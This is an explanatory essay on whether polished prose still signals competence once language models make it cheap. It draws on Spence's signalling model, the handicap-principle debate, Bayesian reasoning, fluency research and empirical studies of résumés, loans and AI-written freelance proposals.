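# Polish and competence in machine-written text: whether good writing still tells readers anything

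## Why would good writing be evidence of competence?

Polish means the surface qualities of writing that a reader can see without knowing the subject: fluency, correct grammar, clear structure, tidy formatting and a confident tone. Readers take it as a sign of competence, which means knowledge or ability in a writer and correctness in an answer. As long as polished prose took skill and hours of work, readers had some reason to infer competence from it. Language models, programs that generate text after training on enormous amounts of it, now produce such prose in seconds and at almost no cost, whether or not the content is right. Economics and the psychology of judgement matter as much as computer science in working out how much readers could ever infer from polish, and how much they still can.

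Suppose a town council asks two engineering firms whether an old footbridge can carry a maintenance truck. Each firm sends a ten-page report with a summary at the front, numbered headings, clean tables and no spelling mistakes. One firm has used strength figures for the wrong grade of steel, so its load limit is twice what the bridge can bear. A councillor with no engineering training can see that both reports are equally well written, but she cannot find the error.

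She is relying on a cue, an observable feature from which a reader infers a quality she cannot see directly. Whether the cue helps her depends on how often good writing and sound engineering go together in the reports she receives. Decoupling is the weakening or loss of that statistical link across a whole population of texts. One well-written report with a bad error in it is not evidence of decoupling, because such reports have always existed.

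### Spence's job market

The standard account of why good writing could be evidence of competence comes from labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and finds out only some time after hiring. The employer can, however, observe other attributes of the applicant. Spence uses "indices" for attributes the applicant cannot change, such as age, and "signals" for those the applicant can acquire with money, time and effort, such as education. Polish is a signal in this sense, because a writer can nearly always add more of it by spending another evening on the draft.

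In Spence's numerical example, a member of Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a member of Group II is worth 2. An amount y of education costs a member of Group I y and a member of Group II y/2. Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive, so it can affect wages only through the information it gives the employer. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education belongs to Group II and anyone with less belongs to Group I, and pays them 2 and 1 accordingly. Education beyond y*, or any amount short of it, adds to an applicant's costs without raising the wage, so each applicant chooses either zero or exactly y*. A member of Group I gets 1 with no education and 2 − y* with it, and so chooses none if y* is greater than 1. A member of Group II gets 1 with no education and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so chooses y* if y* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and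 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

The employer then finds that his educated staff are worth 2 and the others 1, as he expected, so he treats the next applicants the same way. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming, and he calls a set of beliefs, wages and choices that keeps reproducing itself an equilibrium. Economists call this one separating, because good and bad types send different signals; in a pooling equilibrium they send the same one. Nobody needs to be thinking about signalling for this to happen. Applicants buy education because it pays, and writers may polish their reports out of pride or habit.

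The same reasoning applies to writers, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose being thought competent is worth 10 to a writer, in fees or future work, and producing a polished text takes effort worth 4 for a competent writer and 12 for an incompetent one. The gap is plausible because an engineer who understands the bridge already has the right terms and a sensible order for the argument, while someone who doesn't has to construct an imitation of both. The competent writer gains 6 by polishing, while the incompetent writer would lose 2 and so doesn't polish. Polish therefore separates them. If a tool then reduces the effort to 0.5 for both, each gains 9.5 by polishing, and the councillor receives two polished reports and can't tell from the polish which writer is competent.

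Her beliefs may eventually adjust. If 30% of writers are competent and readers come to see that polished reports are no better than average, a polished report is worth only 3 to its writer, on average. Everyone will still polish as long as readers take plain text as a mark of incompetence, because 3 minus 0.5 is more than zero. Spence works out the equivalent case for education, in which every applicant acquires the required amount and the employer learns nothing from it. He concludes that job requirements can be stable even when they convey no information and serve no function. Such requirements are also hard to correct, because nobody applies without the qualification, so the employer never sees how such a person would have done.

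Even a signal that works uses up resources. In Spence's example, raising the education threshold uses up more of them without sorting applicants any better. If the two groups are the same size, everybody would be better off without signalling, because each person would earn the average of 1.5. With signalling, Group I gets 1 and Group II nets less than 1.5 after paying for its education. Polish that takes little effort does save writers work, but whoever needed the sorting loses out, which here means the councillor and anybody who walks under the truck.

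### The cost of a signal and the cost of faking it

The difficulty of producing good prose is not enough to explain why it used to be evidence of competence, though people often give that as the reason. A long dispute in biology shows what the explanation is missing.

Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that ornaments such as the peacock's train are reliable signs of quality because they are a burden, so only a strong male survives while carrying one. He later generalized this into the handicap principle, which holds that signals must be burdensome, even wasteful, to be reliable. Penn and Számadó (2019) recount in *The Handicap Principle* that several early attempts to model Zahavi's first version did not support it, and that Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Then Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, built a game-theoretic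 model with a stable equilibrium in which males advertise their quality honestly. He declared Zahavi's major claims "vindicated", and most biologists accepted this on his word.

Penn and Számadó think Grafen's model instead supports the idea that a signal stays honest because of what it would cost a cheat, and that the cost to an honest signaller hardly matters. In their reading, the model's result depends entirely on Grafen's assumption that the same increase in display costs a poor-quality male more than a good one. They call the model virtually identical to Spence's. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, had already constructed honest equilibria for Grafen's own game in which the signal costs nothing. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, went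 further and derived a general solution in which the cost to an honest signaller at equilibrium can take any value, including a negative one, as when somebody enjoys sending the signal.

The writers show the same thing. The gain from being thought competent stays at 10 throughout, and only the costs change.

| Cost to a competent writer | Cost to an incompetent writer | Who polishes | Does polish tell the reader anything? |
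|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Competent only | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | Both | No, though it is expensive |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | No |
| 0.5 | 12 | Competent only | Yes, though it is nearly free for the honest |
| −1 (enjoys it) | 12 | Competent only | Yes |
| 1 | 9 | Both | No |

In the last row, the two writers' costs, 1 and 9, are as far apart as 4 and 12, yet both writers polish because both costs are below the gain of 10. Spence makes the corresponding point about education, that costs must fall with ability for a signal to work, but that this is not sufficient. The gain must also lie between the two costs. A language model may well leave competent writers some advantage, since they know what to ask for and can spot a bad draft. But that advantage will not keep polish informative if the weaker writer's cost also falls well below the gain.

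Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two accounts on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender, secretly of high or low quality, chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver decided whether to hand over a resource worth 1,200 forints to the sender. Receivers earned the same amount for giving to a high-quality sender as for refusing a low-quality one. The experimenters varied whether the symbol meant to mark high quality cost high-quality senders money, cost them nothing or paid them a bonus. Separately, they varied how much more that symbol cost than the other one: nothing for anyone in one condition, 1,500 forints for everyone in another, and 1,500 for low-quality but only 200 for high-quality senders in the third. Only in the third condition was the extra cost below the value of the resource for high-quality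 senders and above it for low-quality ones.

Senders used the symbol that matched their type 71% of the time in the third condition, against 56% when the extra cost was the same for all and 49% when there was none. Honesty did not differ significantly with what honest senders paid. It was 60% when they paid, 57% when the symbol was free and 59% when it earned them a bonus. The experiment is small and artificial, and even in the favourable condition receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. But the pattern matches what Spence's algebra predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that expense in itself keeps people honest.

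Számadó is an author of all four of these critical papers, so they are not independent verdicts. Still, Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, also says that Zahavi used the handicap label for several distinct ideas, and cites Penn and Számadó for the view that some of them contradict Darwinian logic. Biernaskie (2018), a paper that Grafen co-wrote, treats effectively cost-free signals as products of the same general theory. And Grafen's original argument required that a display cost worse males more; he wrote that it could not work if the cost were the same for good and bad males. Students of prose can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over how much of Zahavi to keep. The common ground, as Stafford puts it in *When trusted signals collapse*, is that a signal has to cost fakers more than it costs the honest if it is to remain reliable.

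Differences in benefit can keep a signal informative, just as differences in cost can, as Penn and Számadó point out. Suppose polish costs every writer 4, but clients find out the incompetent ones so quickly that a good first impression is worth only 3 to those writers. They lose 1 by polishing, so they stop. A costly signal is therefore properly defined as a cue that stays informative because producing it costs more for those who lack the quality, or benefits them less. But if polish costs only 0.5, even a reputation that lasts a week may be worth the trouble. As the cost of polish falls, exposure has to be faster or harsher to deter incompetent writers.

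In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to machine-written text. They describe polish as an imperfect signal of competence before generative AI, and the situation now as a pooling equilibrium, in which expert testimony and fabrication can take the same form. They base their argument partly on the handicap principle, without mentioning that it is disputed. Their conclusion needs only the weaker premise that polished writing used to be harder to produce for people who did not know what they were talking about.

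That premise is less secure than it sounds. Spence remarks that the cost of a signal can fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so a signal may work for some jobs and not others. The cost of polish surely falls with writing skill. It probably falls with knowledge of the subject too, but less steeply. A first-rate engineer working in her third language might face a cost of 11 and send in something clumsy, while a copywriter who has never seen a stress calculation might face a cost of 2. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which models written job applications on Freelancer.com in Spence's manner, accordingly gives abler workers lower effort costs but makes the resulting signals noisy. The reader then can't sort writers perfectly and has to judge by probabilities.

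### What a polished text should make a reader believe

Take 1,000 texts, all by different writers, of whom 30% are competent. Suppose that 90% of the competent writers' texts are polished and 20% of the others'. (The figures are illustrative.) That gives 270 polished texts by competent writers and 140 by incompetent ones. A reader who picks up a polished text should therefore put the chance that its writer is competent at 270 out of 410, or 66%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

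P(competent | polished) = (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.66

Polish has more than doubled the reader's estimate that the writer is competent, from 30% before she saw the text to 66%. If a writing tool then raises the share of writers who produce polished text to 98% among the competent and 95% among the others, without making anyone less able, there will be 294 polished texts by competent writers and 665 by the others. Only 31% of polished texts will then come from competent writers, so polish should raise her estimate by about one percentage point. A reader who keeps to her old rule will still estimate 66%, which is 35 points too high.

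How strongly polish indicates competence depends on the ratio of the two rates, which was 4.5 (90% to 20%) before the tool and is 1.03 after it. Decoupling can also be partial. If competent writers stay at 90% and the others rise only to 50%, a polished text implies a 44% chance that its writer is competent, which is still worth knowing. The error from using the old rule also depends on the base rate. Where 70% of writers are competent, the old rule gives 91% and the correct figure after the change is 71%, so the reader is off by about 20 points instead of 35. Readers who deal mostly with competent writers can therefore keep trusting good prose for quite a while without much harm.

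Lack of polish also becomes weaker evidence of incompetence. Under the old rates, an unpolished text had only a 5% chance of coming from a competent writer, so a busy editor could reasonably reject it. Under the new rates, the chance is 15%. More importantly, only 41 texts in 1,000 are now unpolished, so rejecting them removes almost none of the pile, when it used to remove most of it.

### Validity and reliance

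Bayes' rule gives the belief that a reader ought to hold. To study how readers actually judge, psychologists can use the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the middle of the twentieth century. In this model, a person uses cues to judge a quality that she cannot see, and the cues act as the lens between the quality and her judgement. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the quality, and cue reliance is how much weight the reader gives it. Either can change while the other stays the same.

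In the example above, the validity of polish, measured as its correlation with competence, was 0.65 under the old rates and is 0.07 under the new ones. Suppose a reader's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with polish and depend on nothing else connected with competence. The correlation between her ratings and competence is then 0.8 times the validity of polish, so it falls from 0.52 to 0.06 even though she reads the same way as before.

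Readers become miscalibrated when polish becomes a less valid cue but they rely on it as much as before. A reader is calibrated when answers are right as often as she expects them to be. Discrimination is the separate ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust. A councillor who hears about the new tools and lowers her trust in every polished report to 31% has regained her calibration, but she still can't tell which of the two bridge reports contains the error. She would need a more valid cue than polish to do that.

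Reliance on good writing ought to fall by itself if readers find out how their judgements turn out. Spence's employer sees his staff at work and revises his beliefs with each new round of hiring. The students in Budapest learned the sender's type after every round, and on average they trusted the symbols more when the symbols were more reliable. Even so, when the marked symbol cost everyone the same extra amount, receivers rewarded it 79% of the time and the other symbol 52%, and their decisions were no better than chance. Readers of reports usually get much worse feedback than these students. The councillor may wait years to learn anything from the bridge, and someone who asks a language model about a historical date may never learn that the answer was wrong.

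Reliance on good writing may also lag because people tend to take processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding something, as a sign of truth, without any reasoning about the writer. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, and the less legible ones true about half the time. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, so ease of reading seems to have affected their judgements.

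Such a habit can be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues cite work on memory in which relying on ease is useful where ease varies with some property of the environment. The same could have been true of prose while clear sentences mostly came from people who had thought clearly. But Zhang and colleagues themselves extend the idea from legible letters to well-made paragraphs, and an effect on single statements that people know little about may shrink when a reader has time, expertise and a reason to check. If the effect does carry over, telling readers that polish now takes little effort will correct their beliefs about writers but leave part of the problem in place, because the text will be just as easy to read as before.

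Some people, called raters, are paid to score or compare a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these ratings to train the model towards answers that raters are likely to prefer. A rater who cannot check the content is in the same position as the councillor, except that her preference helps to shape the model's later answers.

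## How well did polish track ability before language models?

Language models can have weakened the link between polish and competence only as much as that link existed before them. Before 2022, economists measured parts of it in markets where the writer's quality later became known, because an employer rated the work or a borrower repaid the loan. Psychologists and education researchers tested whether changing how a text looked or sounded changed readers' opinions.

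Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, distinguish two reasons an employer might prefer a well-written application. On the signalling account, good writing reveals something about the applicant, such as attention to detail, communication skills or general ability. On the clarity account, it only makes the facts in the application easier to understand.

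If good prose is a signal of ability, the councillor reading the bridge reports can learn something about an engineer from his sentences without following his calculations. If good prose only adds clarity, it helps only readers who can follow the calculations, and it helps them find a wrong steel grade as readily as confirm the right one.

The two accounts also differ on what happens when a weak writer gets help. On the signalling account, the help makes the writer look more able than he is, and whoever hires him will tend to be disappointed. On the clarity account, the help lets the employer understand the applicant better, so the employer has no reason to regret hiring him.

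### Half a million résumés

Wiles and colleagues tested this on a large online labour market, where people worldwide sell design, writing, office and programming work. Between 8 June and 14 July 2021, 480,948 people began to register there. The researchers gave a random half of them a writing assistant in the box for describing themselves, which serves as a résumé. The assistant underlined likely mistakes in spelling, grammar, punctuation and word choice, and suggested a correction when the user hovered over one. It ran partly on a language model, but users could not prompt it and it did not write paragraphs for them. Many people never finished registering, so the main analysis covers the 194,700 who wrote something and whose profiles the platform approved. Their résumés averaged about 70 words.

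Shortly before the experiment, new members found about 1.4% less work for each additional mistake in their résumés. The relationship was weaker but still present after adjusting for their line of work and hourly rate. But careful writers may differ from others in many ways that employers can see, which is why the random assignment matters.

The assistant lowered the rate of mistakes by 5%, and weak writers improved most. In their first month, 3.34% of people with the assistant found work, compared with 3.09% of those without it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). In hourly jobs they earned $19.01 on average, compared with $17.25, about 10% more. They had not sent more applications or asked for higher pay, so the difference must have come from employers' choices.

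Employers then rated the workers privately on a scale up to 10. The average was 8.63 without the assistant and 8.56 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups also worked similar hours, and about 8% of each got another job from the same employer. If employers had been treating good grammar as a sign of ability, the assistant would have misled them, and they should have been disappointed with the workers they hired, especially after paying higher wages. The ratings show no clear sign of this, so Wiles and colleagues favour the clarity account.

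However, the evidence that employers were satisfied is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Of every 108 assisted workers who found jobs, about 100 would have found them anyway, and the signalling account predicts disappointment only with the 8 extra hires. Wiles and colleagues allow for this dilution, and calculate a probability of less than 10% that the extra hires were a full standard deviation (2.4 points) worse than the rest. But the extra hires may well have been somewhat worse, since the small gap in average ratings, taken at face value, implies that they scored about 7.6, a point below the others.

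The same arithmetic makes the wage result look odd. If the extra hires alone raised average pay, they must have earned about $41 an hour, but new members were asking for $24 on average. Either the assistant also changed whom employers hired for the other jobs, or chance inflated the estimate.

Wiles and colleagues acknowledge a third explanation, that employers may like clean prose and be wrong to think it informative. If mistakes in a résumé are unrelated to ability, removing some of them will get people hired without making the hires any worse, and the ratings will look the same as they did here. The experiment counts against a strong signalling effect, but it can't distinguish the effect of clearer writing from employers' taste for clean prose. It also settles little about jobs where writing is the product, because too few writers found work for their ratings to be informative. Wiles and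 colleagues leave open the possibility that a writer's résumé does signal ability.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* is more cautious in its published version (*Management Science*, 2025) than in the working paper. In the published version, the researchers, two of whom received funding from the platform, describe writing as "an imperfect signal of ability" and add that clearer text helps employers judge ability. This seems to fit their results better than the working paper's interpretation.

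### Correcting a text and generating one

Wiles and colleagues built a model to show how better writing could raise hiring without making matches worse. In the model, writing a good résumé takes the same effort for able and less able workers, whereas Spence's example relies on the signal being harder for less able workers to acquire. Workers differ instead in what that effort can show, because only the able ones have anything impressive to put on a résumé.

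Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 applicants are able, and that half of those 30 and none of the others write a clear résumé. Employers recognise 15 able workers, and the other 15 make up 18% of the remaining 85 applicants. If a writing tool raises the number of able applicants who write clearly to 25, the other 5 make up only 7% of the remaining 75. The tool has therefore helped employers tell applicants apart. In Spence's model, employers get worse at this if the signal becomes easy enough for everyone to send.

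The crucial assumption is that a weak applicant can't produce the impressive résumé. This is reasonable for software that corrects what a person has already typed, since it doesn't invent a database project for someone who has never built one. A generative model can invent the project, along with a plausible account of the difficulties the applicant overcame. The 2021 experiment is therefore poor evidence that generated applications would leave hiring unharmed, and Wiles and colleagues don't claim that they would. They expect such tools, especially more capable ones, to ruin writing as a signal, if it ever was one.

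Their experiment also ran for only five weeks and gave help to only half of the newcomers, and employers had no particular reason to read résumés differently. It shows how correction affects the applicants who get it when others in the same market do not.

### Typing errors and unpaid bills

Lenders find out more clearly than employers whether they judged someone well. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) examined about 255,000 orders at a German online furniture shop that delivered first and collected payment afterwards. Of the customers who made an error in typing their e-mail address, 5.09% defaulted, against 0.88% of the rest. Of those who typed their name or address entirely in lower case, 2.14% defaulted, against 0.84% of those who used capitals. The lower-case group's default rate was about the same as that of the fifth of customers with the lowest credit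 scores.

This is evidence about care in typing, which is a small part of polish. Some of the e-mail result may be mechanical, because the shop sent its first two payment reminders by e-mail and a customer who had mistyped the address presumably never saw them. The missing capitals are harder to explain this way.

Pressing the shift key takes almost no effort for reliable and unreliable customers alike, so effort can hardly explain why capitals were informative. They were informative because customers did not know that anyone was looking. Such a cue can work for years and then fail as soon as people learn that it counts. Berg and colleagues raise this worry and note that customers could fairly easily change some of the details the shop recorded.

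In *Description-text related soft information in peer-to-peer lending*, Dorfleitner, Priberny and colleagues (2016) studied written loan requests on two European lending platforms. On the less selective platform, spelling errors helped to predict whether a request attracted enough money. Yet among the loans that went ahead, features of the text hardly predicted default on either platform. Lenders may have been relying on a cue that was almost useless for judging who would repay.

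But that conclusion doesn't quite follow, because nobody observes whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. If lenders turned down bad spellers unless the rest of the application was strong, the bad spellers who got loans would have been unusually sound in other respects. Spelling could then fail to predict repayment among funded loans even if it would predict it among all applicants. Researchers did find a link between text and repayment on the American platforms Prosper and Lending Club, where loans with more readable descriptions defaulted less.

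The link between polished writing and getting a loan varied with the borrower's credit. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, analysed 231,144 loan requests that borrowers posted on Prosper in 2007 and 2008. Requests with more spelling and grammar errors were generally less likely to be funded, and those with longer and more formal descriptions were more likely to be. Among borrowers with middling credit, however, requests with more spelling errors were more likely to be funded, as were less formal requests among borrowers with poor credit. Perhaps lenders found a rough account of money troubles more believable than a smooth one, though the pattern alone can't show that.

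Question-and-answer websites are closer to how people now use language models. In 2008 Eugene Agichtein and colleagues trained software to pick out good answers on Yahoo! Answers, using features such as spelling, punctuation, readability and length. These surface features helped, and length helped most. But readers had judged which answers were good, so the result shows that they thought well of long, tidy answers, without showing how often those answers were right.

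### Readers who preferred polish anyway

In 1969 Jon Marshall and Jerry Powers had prospective teachers grade versions of the same essay that differed only in neatness and in spelling and grammar mistakes. The researchers told them to grade the content alone, but mistakes still lowered the grades. This clearly shows that the teachers relied on surface cues, but it can't show that the habit served them badly. In a real class, pupils who spell well may also know more history, and an experiment that gives every essay the same content deliberately removes that relationship.

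Readers also don't reward everything that writers think of as polish. In 2006 Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist, took personal statements from graduate school applications and replaced ordinary words with longer ones from a thesaurus. Readers became less willing to admit the applicant. In another experiment, people who read a complicated translation of Descartes rated the author less intelligent than people who read a plainer one. Oppenheimer's explanation was that text that is hard to read, or low in processing fluency, makes its author seem less able.

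This finding seems to conflict with the pattern in science, where before 2022 papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published. The two may be compatible, because complexity can be informative when the subject requires it and off-putting when it doesn't. A physicist often needs a long word because no short one has the same meaning, whereas the long words Oppenheimer took from a thesaurus made the text harder to read without adding meaning.

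The best-known case of polish without substance is a lecture that Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly described in 1973. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, and had him speak on game theory in the education of physicians. He spoke with warmth and humour, but his talk was full of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant references. Three audiences of professionals, 55 people in all, mostly rated it favourably. None of them saw a comparable lecture with real content, so nobody knows how much higher they would have rated one. When Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the study with the original film four decades later, students again enjoyed the lecture and rated it well, but when asked directly, they did not think they had learned much.

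### Machine-made polish before language models

Software could already produce text that looked expert but had no content. In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, then students at MIT, wrote SCIgen, a program that fills hand-written sentence templates with random computer-science terms and adds graphs and references. A conference accepted one of its papers as a "non-reviewed" contribution. Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé later searched the scientific literature for phrases typical of the program and in 2021 reported 243 published papers generated wholly or partly by it.

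Any computer scientist who carefully read a paragraph of such a paper would have seen that it meant nothing. So the episode is better evidence that some conferences and publishers weren't reading the papers than that polish fooled experts. It does show how far a text could get on format alone when nobody checked it.

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, targeted essay-grading software, which always relies on the surface features of writing. He and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. In 2014 he submitted a BABEL essay on privacy to a commercial grading program, which gave it 5.4 out of 6.

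Automated essay graders were trained on essays that people had graded, and relied on features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features are fairly valid cues among students, because a student who can handle subordinate clauses and unusual words can usually write an essay. But the cues depended on students being the writers. BABEL, a program that generated nonsense essays, could produce the same features without that ability, and the graders had no way to detect that the writer was no longer a student.

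People had help with their writing long before language models, and it weakened the link between polish and ability. Politicians and executives had ghostwriters, scientists could pay an editor to correct their English, and by the 1990s anyone with a word processor had a spellchecker. Each of these made polish easier to achieve for some people, so polish partly reflected other things, such as money or a native command of English. That matters in a global market like the one Wiles and colleagues studied, where over 80% of the jobseekers lived in countries whose native language isn't English. But an editor charges for every page and takes days, and a spellchecker can't repair a muddled argument. Correct spelling had therefore become much easier to produce, while writing a well-organised explanation had become only somewhat easier.

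### Which kinds of polish were informative?

Readers could learn more from mistakes than from their absence. In the German furniture shop, customers who mistyped their e-mail address were nearly six times as likely to default as the others. A mistyped address raised the estimated risk from 0.94% to 5.09%, while a correct one lowered it only to 0.88%. But about 93% of the customers who defaulted had typed their address correctly, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the correlation between the error and default was only about 0.05. Something similar probably holds for spelling in a report. Many errors may be a reason for concern, but a clean page is weak evidence of ability because most people hand one in.

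Ability was most strongly associated with writing tailored to a particular reader. On Freelancer.com, where employers paid for tailored proposals but not measurably for clean English, Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of 0.55 between proposal quality and worker ability before language models. Their quality measure gives each tailoring criterion twice the weight of criteria such as clear English and a professional tone. They infer ability from a model of how workers bid and how much effort they make, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

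The difference between tailoring and clean English makes sense given the effort each required. An applicant could write one good paragraph about himself, or pay somebody to write it, and paste it into every application. Galdin and Silbert therefore gave no credit for tailoring to a proposal almost identical to another by the same worker. To show that he understood a particular job, an applicant had to read the advertisement, know enough to see what was difficult about the task, and write something new each time.

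## What happened when polished writing became cheap for everyone?

A language model can read a job advertisement and write a tailored proposal in seconds. Applicants could use ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for this from its release on 30 November 2022, but they had to paste in the advertisement themselves. In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a button for paying members that used a language model to write a proposal from the advertisement and the member's profile. Members could edit the proposal or send it unchanged, and employers couldn't see who had used the button.

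### Scoring proposals and timing applicants

Galdin and Silbert studied fixed-price coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Their sample has about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications, each consisting of a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 for roughly poor, adequate or good.

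Five of the questions are about tailoring: whether the applicant has clearly read the details of the advertisement, avoided boilerplate, understood the task's goal, understood its complexity, and shown initiative in tackling it. The other four are generic: whether the proposal names the skills the job needs, gives evidence of relevant experience, uses clear and mostly grammatical English, and has a professional tone. The tailoring answers count double, and the total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample that people also graded, the model's scores differed from a human grader's about as much as two human graders' scores differed from each other.

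Galdin and Silbert measured effort by how long an applicant took to apply after first clicking on the advertisement. Employers never see this time, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. The measure is crude, since applicants may spend some of that time on other things, and it is missing or implausible for about 30% of applications.

Before ChatGPT, the pattern was close to what Spence's model predicts. Applicants who spent longer wrote higher-scoring proposals, even when Galdin and Silbert compared proposals by the same person. Among hired workers, those who had spent longer on the application were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

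The table compares this period with the last four months of the sample, from late March to July 2024, when the platform's tool had been available to applicants for about a year.

| Galdin and Silbert's measure | Before ChatGPT | March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut worth as much to an applicant as one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
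| Change in score when the same applicant takes twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the platform's tool, −0.24 with it |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | about zero |

### Proposals still differed, but the differences meant less

Once everyone could use a language model, proposals' scores became more spread out. Proposals from the platform's tool averaged 11.88, while many applicants kept sending short, generic ones. Employers could therefore still tell a tailored proposal from a careless one. Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals had won jobs at nearly four times the average rate, but afterwards hiring hardly varied with the score.

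Applicants were still sending different signals, so this is not quite pooling in Spence's sense, but the difference now depended heavily on who had used a tool. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined the same platform and found that use varied widely among workers who had tried the button. About 39% used it for fewer than a tenth of their applications, and more than 17% used it for over nine-tenths.

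The link between effort and score changed most for proposals written with the tool. The same applicant scored lower when he took longer, perhaps because the unedited output already had everything the nine questions measured and his edits could only remove some of it. Among proposals written without the tool, those that took longer still scored higher, though the link was somewhat weaker than before. Some of these applicants had presumably used ChatGPT elsewhere. Galdin and Silbert's summary that effort no longer predicts the score is therefore too sweeping.

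Editing may also have helped more than the scores suggest. Cui and colleagues measured the time between clicking the button and sending the letter. Workers sent over 75% of machine-drafted letters within a minute. When the same worker spent about three and a half minutes longer, his chance of a job offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.6%. This may be because workers took more trouble over jobs that suited them, or because their edits added something employers wanted that neither research team's measure of tailoring picked up.

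The results on completed jobs are the most direct evidence that polished writing became decoupled from competence. In 2024, workers who had spent twice as long on their application were about 3 percentage points more likely to get a five-star completion, almost the same difference as before ChatGPT. Diligent applicants were still better workers, but a high-scoring proposal was no longer a sign of diligence.

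These results cover only workers who got the job, and leaving out the other applicants can hide a real link, just as leaving out unfunded loans can. This problem should, if anything, have been worse before ChatGPT, when employers gave proposals more weight, so it is unlikely to explain why the link disappeared.

### A simulated market without written signals

None of these comparisons shows whether employers ended up hiring less able people, because language models also changed the work itself and the number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. To isolate the effect of losing the written signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated a market with no written signal, where employers see only the price and characteristics such as reputation and country.

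In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without proposals to go by, they choose more on price, and able workers tend to need higher pay to accept a job. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers end up about as well off as before, because they hire less able people but also pay less, so most of the loss falls on workers.

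In the model, proposals carry no information, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. Employers also turned to other evidence, such as reputation. After ChatGPT, a reputation score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as a price cut of $46.24, compared with $27.96 before. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that this evidence was a poor replacement for proposals, because reputation and the other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. The 19% and 14% figures are best read as estimates of the damage if written signals failed completely and nothing better replaced them.

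### How quickly employers adjusted

Galdin and Silbert also tracked employers' response in two-month windows. Before ChatGPT, applicants whose proposals scored 3 points higher were 30% to 40% more likely to get the job. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and was down to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool. Scores rose sharply only with the platform's tool, so employers seem to have started giving less weight to good proposals before most of the improvement happened.

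Cui and colleagues looked more closely at 2023, using 5.5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement. This takes less computation than asking a language model nine questions, but an applicant can score well by repeating the employer's words. The researchers used workers on cheaper membership plans, who had no access to the button, as a comparison group.

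Using the button raised a letter's tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance that the employer would reply by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, though this estimate is imprecise. The gain in tailoring lasted, but the gain in replies faded after two months. In the five months after the launch, the link between tailoring and getting a reply was 51% weaker than in the three months before it, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer was 79% weaker. ChatGPT was already available in those three earlier months, so the full decline may have been larger.

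Cui and colleagues explain the decline with a small model. A letter's quality equals the worker's productivity plus random noise, and using the tool adds a fixed amount, A. An employer can't tell whether a letter was written with the tool, so she subtracts A times the probability that it was. Better letters are more likely to have been written with the tool, so she subtracts more from them, and her estimate of the worker's productivity rises less steeply with the letter's quality.

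If everybody used such a tool, the employer could subtract A, the amount it adds, from every letter and sort workers as well as before. In this model, the damage comes from not knowing who had help. The model assumes that everyone gains the same amount, but the workers who had tailored their letters best before the launch gained 27% less from access to the button than those who had tailored them worst. A tool that improves weak letters more than strong ones makes them harder to tell apart even when everybody uses it.

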